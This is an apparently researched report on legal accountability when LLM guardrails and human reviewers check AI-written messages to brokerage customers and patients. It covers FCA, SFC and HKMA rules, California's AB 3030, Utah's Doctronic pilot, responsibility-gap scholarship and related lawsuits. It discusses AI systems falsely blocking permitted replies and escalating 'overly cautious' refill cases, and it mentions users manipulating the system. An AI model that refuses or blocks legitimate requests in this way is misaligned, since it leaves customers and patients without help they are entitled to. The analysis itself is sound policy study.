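UK law holds the firm responsible for its messages and doesn't require a licensed person to sign each one. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business can't promote investments unless it is authorised or an authorised firm has approved the promotion. An authorised brokerage can therefore answer its own customers without separate approval. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the brokerage's messages to be fair, clear and not misleading, whether people, software or both checked them.

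Firms face stricter requirements when they approve promotions for an unauthorised business. Since February 2024, most have needed specific permission from the FCA to do this, and they must have suitable expertise in the product. A firm would struggle to demonstrate that expertise if only a guardrail had checked the promotion.

The UK's rules also cover false blocks more clearly than FINRA's proposal does. The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must communicate in a way that customers can understand, test important communications where appropriate, and avoid putting unreasonable barriers in the way of customers who need support. A firm could breach the duty if its guardrail repeatedly blocks answers about how to withdraw money, even if the guardrail never lets a misleading message through. For most complaints,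 a firm normally has eight weeks to send a final response or explain why it can't, and a blocked draft doesn't extend that deadline.

It is easier to identify who is accountable for the system in the UK, because the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes individual managers responsible for defined areas of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can act against her if it shows that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager who had approved the guardrail's error limits, read its audit results and acted on them would be in a much better position than one who had only signed a policy on AI.

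The FCA has generally preferred to apply these existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones, so firms must work out which steps are reasonable for an LLM judge. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how the consumer protection rules apply to AI and what the FCA expects of senior managers.

### Hong Kong

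Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has been more specific about when a person should read generated text. Its November 2024 circular to licensed firms on generative AI language models classifies investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these, the SFC expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before the client receives it. The firm should also validate the model, test whether small changes to a prompt alter the answer, and tell clients that they are dealing with AI.

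If the fund reply amounted to investment advice, the SFC would therefore expect a Hong Kong brokerage to have someone read it before sending it, even to a single customer. In the US, the same reply would probably be correspondence, which needs no advance approval. The SFC's test depends on what the message does for the client, while FINRA's current test depends heavily on how many people receive it. The SFC's approach makes more sense for an LLM that writes each reply individually, because a personal answer can do more harm to its reader than a general advertisement. However, the circular emphasizes factual accuracy, so a reviewer might confirm that the fund had paid about 5% a year and overlook the implied guarantee in the next sentence.

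In an August 2024 circular, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which regulates banks, asked them to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of any customer-facing use of generative AI, so that the output is accurate and not misleading. As far as practicable, banks should also let customers opt out of generative AI or ask for a person to step in. If opting out isn't feasible, customers should have a way to request a review. These options let a customer reach a person when the guardrail has wrongly blocked her message, provided she realises that something is missing.

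The circular doesn't define when the early stage ends, so a bank that wanted to reduce human review would have to make its own case for doing so. A random audit of passed messages would be much better evidence than a year without complaints, because customers may not recognise a bad answer.

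## What must a health provider do when software approves or blocks a message?

No general US rule requires a clinician to approve each AI-written message to a patient, the way FINRA requires a principal to approve most mass communications. Clinics must instead follow state laws on disclosure and licensed judgement, federal medical device rules, and medical boards' standards for physicians. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, deals most directly with messages. It lets a clinic either have a clinician read the message or tell the patient that AI wrote it.

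### California's disclaimer and its exemption

AB 3030 applies when a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, so it covers the ibuprofen reply but not appointment reminders or bills. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*, requires a disclaimer that generative AI produced the message, along with clear instructions for reaching a person. An email must carry the disclaimer at the top, a chat must display it throughout, and an audio message must give it at the start and the end.

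Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message. A guardrail's approval doesn't count as this review, however accurate the guardrail is.

The law doesn't define review. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to open the patient's chart, keep a record, or have expertise in the subject. Its definition of a provider covers most of California's licensed health professions, so a dentist or a physical therapist could in principle review the ibuprofen reply. FINRA's supervision rule is stricter about what counts as review, because just opening a message doesn't satisfy it.

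This gives clinics a reason to claim review that barely happened. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a day. Clinicians would need 33 hours to check each one against the chart for two minutes, but only 50 minutes to click "approve" after three seconds on each. The clinic could record either as review and leave out the disclaimer. Patients could then get no warning about drafts that nobody had really checked. Physicians in the simulation missed most planted errors even when they had time to edit.

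Penalties for a health facility can reach $25,000 per violation, according to *California AB 3030* (Wrigley, 2024), and physicians answer to their medical board. But a regulator would struggle to prove a violation if the clinic's records showed only that someone had clicked a button. A clinic that wants to defend its use of the exemption should record who reviewed each message, how long it was open and whether the reviewer looked at the chart. It can also keep the disclaimer on messages a clinician has reviewed, since the law exempts those messages but doesn't forbid disclosure.

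The disclaimer doesn't make unreviewed medical advice lawful either. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in California, and AI may not diagnose or treat a patient. A clinic that let software recommend ibuprofen with the required disclaimer but without a clinician's review could comply with AB 3030 and still face a claim of unlicensed practice.

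### How disclosure affects patients

Telling patients that AI wrote a message seems to reduce their satisfaction only slightly. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Participants read invented exchanges about a medication refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan, with replies written by either GPT-3.5 or physicians. The researchers told participants that a clinician had written the reply, that AI had written it, or nothing about its author, regardless of who had actually written it.

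Participants rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the researchers attributed a reply to AI than when they attributed it to a clinician, and 0.09 points lower than when they named no author. Replies attributed to AI satisfied 78% of participants, compared with 82% for replies attributed to a clinician and 81% for replies with no named author. The seriousness of the topic did not significantly change the effect.

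In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI use. A third put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The wording might not satisfy AB 3030, which requires the clinic to state that generative AI produced the message. It would also be misleading if Dr. T. had only clicked "approve".

The survey is a limited guide to practice because its participants were volunteers, and about 80% of those who gave their education had a degree. Physicians had also already checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the survey measured how disclosure affects satisfaction with sound advice. It can't show whether a disclaimer would prompt patients to question unsafe advice, such as a recommendation to take ibuprofen with warfarin, and that is the main way disclosure could prevent harm.

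### Laws that require licensed judgement

Other state laws reserve certain decisions for licensed people, regardless of what the patient knows about AI. These laws differ in whom they cover and what they forbid.

| Law | Who must decide or review | What software may not do | Who faces penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, on insurers' coverage decisions | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | The insurer; a health plan's wilful violation is a crime |
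| Illinois's 2025 act on AI in therapy | The licensed therapist, who must approve any AI-written recommendation or treatment plan | Make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations, or detect emotions or mental states | The person or company responsible, up to $10,000 per violation |
| California AB 1979, from January 2027 | Nobody for each message, but providers must protect clinicians' independent judgement | Independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence | The facility or clinician, through their usual regulator |

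SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, amid lawsuits over insurers' use of software to refuse care. It requires the software to use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Insurers must also review its performance periodically and open it to inspection. Washington has a similar law, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. SB 1120's ban covers denials, delays and changes but not approvals, so it targets the insurer's equivalent of a false block. The ban wouldn't apply to the ibuprofen reply, because the clinic isn't deciding on coverage.

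Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. Hooper Lundy, a US health law firm, describes it as one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making. A therapist may still use AI to schedule appointments or draft messages about logistics, but remains fully responsible for its output.

Under the act, a therapist may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if the therapist reviews the result. A guardrail that scans a client's message for signs of despair and escalates it could therefore be unlawful, even though it is meant to get the message to a person faster. A practice in Illinois should take legal advice before using one.

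### California's weaker duty to preserve judgement

California's legislature first considered requiring clinicians to use their own judgement, but settled for protecting their ability to do so. The April 2026 draft of AB 1979 barred clinical decisions based solely on software, according to an earlier analysis by the Medical Board of California. It also required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on the software's output. The draft counted patient education about health problems as a clinical decision, so it would probably have covered many portal replies.

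By July, the bill required only "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement. The governor signed it on 30 September, and Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes the duty in similar terms. A clinic could argue that an override button meets this duty, even if reviewers have no time to use it. The ban on AI independently performing licensed functions is stricter. The July version also exempted communication that doesn't involve professional judgement, such as reminders and notices of updated records.

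On the same day, the governor vetoed AB 2575, which would have barred retaliation against clinicians who override the software. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected to making the Labor Commissioner decide clinical questions beyond that office's expertise. He also vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health, partly because it would have required a professional to directly approve routine screening results.

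These vetoes matter for message review because a hospital can keep a physician's right to override in its policy and still penalise her for being slow. If she stops one draft in ten while her colleagues stop one in a hundred, she may be wasting time, or she may be the only one reading the drafts properly. The hospital can't tell which from the override rate alone, so it would also need an expert to re-read her messages blind.

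### When is a message check a medical device?

In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

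- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that advises patients can't meet the third condition. The distinction makes sense because a physician who sees a recommendation for ibuprofen can check the chart, notice that the patient takes warfarin and reject the advice, while most patients don't know what to ask. The exemption therefore assumes that a competent person reviews the software's advice before it reaches the patient.

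The conditions predate LLM guardrails, so the following classifications are interpretations.

| What the guardrail does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Checks whether a reply is polite and easy to read | Not a device, because it has no medical purpose |
| Warns a physician that ibuprofen conflicts with the patient's warfarin and shows both entries | Exempt |
| Gives the physician a risk score of 0.62 and no reason | Not exempt, because she can't review the basis for the score |
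| Decides alone whether treatment advice goes to a patient | Not exempt, and possibly a device |

Losing the exemption doesn't always mean the maker needs the FDA's permission, because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk functions, including some that help patients manage their own conditions. But a clinic could change a guardrail's regulatory status without changing its code. If physicians stopped reading the drafts and the guardrail released them directly, the software would no longer support a professional.

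Under the fourth condition, the FDA has also treated software for urgent decisions as outside the exemption, because a professional in a hurry may not have time to review its reasoning. A physician with 60 drafts to clear before lunch faces similar pressure, but the FDA's test is based on what the maker intends the software to do, so a clinic's workload might not affect it.

### Recalibrating a device

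If a guardrail is a device that needs the FDA's permission, its maker may also need permission to change it significantly. Applying again after every batch of reviewers' corrections would be impractical. In December 2022 Congress gave makers the option of describing future changes in their application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

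The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices divides a plan into three parts. The right-hand column has suggestions for how they could apply to a guardrail that screens medication advice.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Add corrected cases about drug interactions once a month, without extending the guardrail to children |
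| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the update | Two pharmacists label each case, and the update goes out only if it passes a frozen test set |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control the risks | The guardrail catches more interactions but may hold back more acceptable replies |

This structure works well for monthly batches of corrections but poorly for software that applies each correction within seconds, because the maker would have to show in advance that changes it hasn't seen will be safe. The protocol also needs a pass mark, such as catching all 59 dangerous interactions in a test set, and a supply of new cases to keep the monthly test useful.

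The plan belongs to the vendor, so a hospital that rewrites the rubric itself can't assume that the plan covers the change. The hospital should ask which corrections it may make locally and which it has to send to the vendor. A change that gives the guardrail a new purpose, such as screening cancer advice instead of painkiller advice, would normally need a new application.

### Utah's plan for withdrawing review

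Utah is testing a gradual move from full human review to occasional sampling. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process prescription renewals there. Patients confirm their identity, photograph their pill bottle or its label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI then recommends renewal or sends the case to a physician. It can't start new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled drugs.

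The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Human review shrinks in three phases:

1. **Before issue.** Physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches the pharmacy.
2. **After issue.** The AI sends prescriptions directly for the next 1,000 patients, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
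3. **Sampling.** Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

An LLM judge also reviews every interaction, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and refer it to a physician.

Accounts of the thresholds differ. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample. The director of Utah's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the numbers may have changed.

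The agreement specifies how many patients each phase needs and lists measures such as how often the AI agrees with physicians, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the state's medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), adds only that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase.

If a review of 250 patients found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, that upper limit would be 0.24%. The programme covers 191 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. Most would probably take common medicines, and the batch might include nobody on flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug on the list that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would provide much stronger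 evidence.

Sampling finds common errors more reliably than rare ones. Suppose two of the 1,000 renewals the AI makes in a month are dangerous. A 10% sample would miss both about 81% of the time, and a 5% sample about 90% of the time.

### What the first results show

Doctronic's physicians reviewed every case in the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of the clinical escalations "overly cautious".

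The table converts the percentages into counts per 1,000 requests, assuming that the figures for clinical escalations apply to all 280 escalated cases.

| | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated |
|---|---|---|
| First physician agreed | 655 | 193 |
| First physician disagreed or wanted more information | 65 | 87 |

By the first physician's standard, the AI recommended renewal in 65 of the 258 cases that needed more caution, a false-pass rate of 25%. If approval by either physician is enough, the number of false passes falls to about 22 and the rate to 10%. That change more than halves the apparent rate, though it raises the headline figure only from 91% to 97%. The lower rate may be fairer, because a physician can ask for more information without finding a renewal dangerous.

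However, the second review could only improve the result, because the second physician checked the cases where the first had doubts but not the 655 where the first had agreed. The second physician therefore could not find errors that the first had missed. A fair test would also include a random sample of the agreed cases. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though Utah has started an independent review.

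The reviewers also relied on information that the AI had gathered. A patient taking apixaban, a blood thinner on the programme's list, might buy ibuprofen at a supermarket and not think to mention it. Prescription records wouldn't show the purchase, and a physician reading the AI's summary would see nothing wrong. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record. That record could show more past diagnoses and test results, but it might not show the ibuprofen.

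Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. That could remove up to 87 false blocks per 1,000 requests, but it may also turn some of the 193 correct escalations into false passes. The company should therefore test the change while physicians still review every case. A version released during the sampling phase would get much less scrutiny than the version whose results justified the move to sampling.

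According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. The company rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

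### Objections, discipline and insurance

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension in April 2026. The board had learned of it only after launch. Its members argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the drug still works. Without this review, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

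The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the board's concern about the first phase but not about later phases, when the state plans to end physician approval of every renewal. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The state had consulted practising medical specialists before the launch.

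Some experts believe Doctronic's software also needs FDA oversight because it makes decisions about treatment. The company considers the software part of medical practice, which states regulate. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Under the agreement, Utah won't discipline a prescriber whose only involvement is having their name on an AI renewal, provided they had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients keep their right to seek compensation. Doctronic must cover claims against the state agencies that arise from its work, but the agreement doesn't require malpractice insurance or set a minimum amount. News reports at the launch said that the company had obtained a policy covering the AI. Because the agreement doesn't require this policy, the state has less control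 over whether the coverage is large enough or stays in force.

The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, so all its published results come from renewals that a physician could stop. By October 2026, Utah had expanded the experiment to include pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### When software holds back an urgent reply

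Correctly blocking a draft can still leave a patient without an answer. Blocking the ketoacidosis draft in the physician simulation would have prevented dangerous advice, but the child would still have needed emergency care within hours. The clinic should hold the draft and immediately send the parent's message to a person.

Few of the laws set a time limit. AB 3030 has none, and Utah's agreement provides for "immediate physician attention" in urgent cases without defining "immediate" in minutes. California insurers must decide a request within 72 hours when a patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health. A single time limit would not suit a clinic's inbox, because a patient with chest pain may need an answer in minutes, while one with a sore knee can usually wait a day. Clinics have a general duty to respond as a reasonably careful clinic would.

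The delay can easily go unnoticed because the physician never sees the draft, the software has completed its task, and the patient assumes that someone is reading her message. The clinic can prevent this by naming one person on each shift who must open held messages and a second person who gets an alert if the first doesn't act in time. Outside working hours, that may mean paying for an on-call nurse or telling patients clearly that nobody reads messages at night.

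The order in which staff review flagged messages also matters, because some patients may wait hours. If a clinic's guardrail flags 67 of 1,000 messages a day and a nurse spends three minutes on each, reviewing them takes over three hours. Sorting by the guardrail's risk score wouldn't reliably put the most urgent messages first, because the score measures problems with the draft, not the patient's condition. A harmless draft might be a reply to a message about a blood clot. The clinic needs to assess urgency from the patient's own words, even when the draft passed the guardrail.

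A standard reply can go out in the meantime, as with a brokerage's urgent notices. A clinic's reply should confirm receipt, say by when someone will respond, and list symptoms that need an ambulance. If a clinician writes the reply and the software only sends it, it shouldn't need AB 3030's disclaimer. The clinic should measure how long each patient waited for a person to read the message and pay most attention to the longest waits, because an average of 40 minutes could include a parent who waited until the next morning.

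### The physician who signs

Medical boards generally hold physicians to the same standard whether or not they use AI. The Medical Board of California lets physicians use AI as a tool and doesn't require them to meet the patient in person, as long as the care meets the standard of a reasonably careful physician in similar circumstances. If a physician approves the ibuprofen reply without checking whether the patient takes blood thinners, the board can ask whether a careful physician would have checked. The guardrail's approval might help explain the mistake, but it wouldn't lower the standard.

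The Federation of State Medical Boards expects physicians who use AI to apply their own judgement to its output, to be able to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation, and to answer for any harm. It set out these expectations in April 2024 guidance, which the Medical Board of California cites in its *Legislative Analysis* (2024). The guidance doesn't bind state boards, which make their own decisions about discipline.

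A medical board can discipline a physician for approving a reply, but it has less power over the others who shaped the draft. It doesn't license the vendor that built the guardrail, the labeller who marked similar replies as acceptable, or the manager who gave her 60 drafts to clear in one morning. AB 1979 will put some responsibility on California's clinics and hospitals from January 2027. A physician who can't review drafts properly in the time available should tell her employer in writing and stop approving the ones she hasn't read.

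## Who is responsible when the check and the reviewer both fail?

The operator usually has to answer to the customer or patient, but that doesn't settle who could have noticed the fault, who can repair it or who should bear the cost. A tribunal can order a brokerage to compensate a customer for the fund reply without learning which label or setting let it through. Scholars disagree about whether nobody is responsible for some of the harm in such cases or people just stop looking too soon.

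### Can harm occur with nobody responsible?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harm that it would be unfair to blame on anyone. His premise is that people are responsible only for outcomes they control, which means they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control and responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a learning machine changes its own rules in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour.

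One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. An LLM judge that stores reviewers' corrections within seconds raises the same problem, because nobody at the brokerage can predict which of tomorrow's replies it will pass.

The best reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict each accident. A brokerage that has measured its guardrail's sensitivity at 90% knows that about 20 of its 200 weekly violations will get through, though not which ones. It chose to send messages at that error rate. Matthias objects that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible, but he comes close to accepting the reply when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. A brokerage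 that never measured the rate has a weaker excuse, because it could have run an audit.

The brokerage also chooses how much control to give up. It can hold corrections until they pass a regression test, and it can freeze the guardrail between releases. As Matthias points out, nobody can read a retrained classifier to see what it failed to learn, but with these controls a person will at least have approved each version.

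Matthias considers a lung cancer detector meant for areas without pathologists. He rejects the idea of closing the gap by having an expert check every output and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need the detector if an expert were available. Brokerages and clinics do have experts, but they are limited by the cost of review, which Matthias also mentions as a limit on supervision. Reading all 10,000 messages would take 333 hours a week, so an expert with less time must either skip some or sign messages she hasn't read.

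### Why the reviewer tends to get the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often blame whoever was closest to an accident, even if that person had little control. Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

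In 2018 a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

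The human operator doesn't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. The ibuprofen reply looks more like the Uber crash, because the physician's name is on the message, anyone who opens the chart can see her mistake, and the patient's family will hear about it long before anyone examines the calibration set.

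Elish writes about perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and her concept can't show how much blame a person deserves. The Uber driver may have been looking at a phone, and the physician did approve dangerous advice. Several people can be responsible for the same harm, so evidence that a manager set an impossible workload implicates the manager but doesn't clear the physician.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) suggest in *Humans in the Loop* that it is fair to hold the reviewer responsible when she has enough power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Research on "meaningful human control" similarly examines how much influence and awareness a person needs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) presents this research as an attempt to bridge responsibility gaps. A physician with 60 drafts to clear before lunch has the power to stop the ibuprofen reply and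 the training to see the danger. But she may lack the time, and if the software doesn't display the medication list, she may also lack the information.

Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators often put reviewers in this position by accident. Regulators assume that people will supply what machines lack, so they add a person without considering how the two affect each other. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They also identify nine roles that a law might intend for the person, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, protecting jobs and taking the blame. A reviewer needs time and independent facts to correct errors, but can take the blame just by signing. California's AB 3030 doesn't require review, but it waives the AI disclaimer for reviewed messages without defining review, so a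 clinic can omit the disclaimer even if the reviewer only signs off.

A regulator could reply that it can at least question and discipline a person, while nobody may end up responsible for a whole system. Even with a defined role, a reviewer who works slowly enough to find most errors will delay urgent replies.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide. The promise of oversight then makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and when the algorithm fails, blame shifts to front-line staff from the leaders who adopted it and the vendors who sold it. Requiring human oversight remains popular. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) finds this approach in the White House's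 National Policy Framework and in new state legislation.

Defenders of these policies can argue that poor review is better than none, since a reviewer who misses 65% of violations still stops 35%. This is a good argument if the operator would have used the software anyway. But a clinic's board might never have let a model draft medication advice without the promise that a physician would check it. In that case, the ineffective review helped cause the harm. It is hard to tell which happened unless the clinic recorded why it launched the system.

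### Does the operator always answer?

On a simpler view, the operator is always responsible, so there is no gap in responsibility. It chose the software, profits from it and can spread the cost of mistakes across its customers. Courts can also hold a company liable without identifying the employee at fault. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, supports part of this view.

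Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares while booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts that Moffatt sought a refund based on the chatbot's incorrect advice. The airline refused and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) reports that the tribunal disagreed and awarded him $650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Hedley calls its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024).

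Even under this decision, the operator doesn't always have to pay. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists the tribunal's five findings: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was misleading, the airline was negligent, Moffatt relied on the statement, and he lost money as a result. The brokerage's customer could fail to prove several of these. She might have bought the bond fund anyway. Or the brokerage might show that it had tested and audited its guardrail carefully, in which case she would bear the loss even though the reply was misleading. She might have other claims, such as breach of contract, and a regulator could still act against the brokerage.

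An operator that pays may still leave the fault in place. The tribunal didn't need to find out who at Air Canada could have known that the chatbot was wrong, and it awarded money rather than ordering a repair. According to Business Law Today, the airline had told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The tribunal didn't establish how many other customers got the same advice. It also didn't divide the cost between the airline and any vendor, because the claim was only against the airline.

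Moffatt's award was too small to justify much spending on prevention. Labelling 2,950 messages, the number in the earlier test for a 5% miss rate, takes nearly 100 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $4,900, as much as seven or eight such awards. A company that expected only a few similar claims a year could save money by not testing.

### Did the licensed reviewers really decide?

Two US health insurers face lawsuits over whether their doctors made the decisions they approved. Both insurers had licensed reviewers, but the plaintiffs say software effectively decided.

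*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns nH Predict, which estimates how much care patients will need after leaving hospital. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements. UnitedHealth says that physicians make the coverage decisions and that nH Predict only helps plan care.

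In February 2025 the court allowed part of the case to continue. The *Joint Status Report* (2025) states that the court found it had jurisdiction over the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. These claims rely on plan documents that promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

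UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" for the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025. Albarazi (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case* that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of records, including some on whether the tool was designed to override doctors' judgement. Chipman and Graham (2026) attribute the order to the plaintiffs' focus on whether UnitedHealth had kept its contractual promises, in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. A clinic that promises patients a physician will review every reply could face a similar claim.

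A physician could have signed every denial without being free to disagree, so asking whether software replaced physicians may be too simple. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict estimated. If that is true, a physician's signature would be weak evidence of who decided. Better evidence would be how often physicians departed from the estimate, how long they spent on each case and whether the company penalised those who often disagreed.

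The complaint also alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials and won more than 90% of those appeals. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 90% figure isn't nH Predict's error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and the other 99,800 denials might contain a much smaller share of errors.

By mid-August 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota had not decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians. In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on class certification to September. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence.

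The lawsuits against Cigna concern PxDx, software that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim matches the procedure. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account and describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of one lawsuit proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

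### Five failures

The table lists several ways the running examples can fail and who could act in each case. The last column shows whether the party that could detect and correct the fault is also the one legally exposed.

| Failure | Who could detect it? | Who could correct it? | Who is legally exposed? | Same party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labeller marks the fund reply as acceptable | A second labeller or an auditor | Whoever approves the calibration set | The brokerage, and perhaps a principal who approved the reply | Only if the brokerage does its own labelling |
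| A clinic keeps an outdated threshold | Someone who audits passed messages and knows how the patients have changed | Whoever controls the threshold | The clinic and the approving physician | Same organisation, different people |
| A vendor silently updates the judge's model | The vendor, or the brokerage if it keeps testing | Mainly the vendor | First the brokerage | No |
| A physician approves the ibuprofen reply after a warning | The physician, a second reader or a pharmacist | The physician for this reply, the clinic for her workload | The physician and the clinic | Largely |
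| The guardrail blocks a correct urgent reply | Whoever monitors held messages | The clinic | The clinic, if the patient finds out | Yes, but the clinic may have little reason to look |

Suppose a contractor at a labelling company wrongly labels the fund reply as acceptable, and the guardrail starts to pass 36 similar replies a week. If nobody notices for 14 weeks, about 500 customers will receive an implied guarantee. They can complain to the brokerage but usually have no contract with the labelling company and don't know it exists. The brokerage can recover its losses from that company only if the contract or general law allows it, and a promise to redo faulty labels wouldn't be enough.

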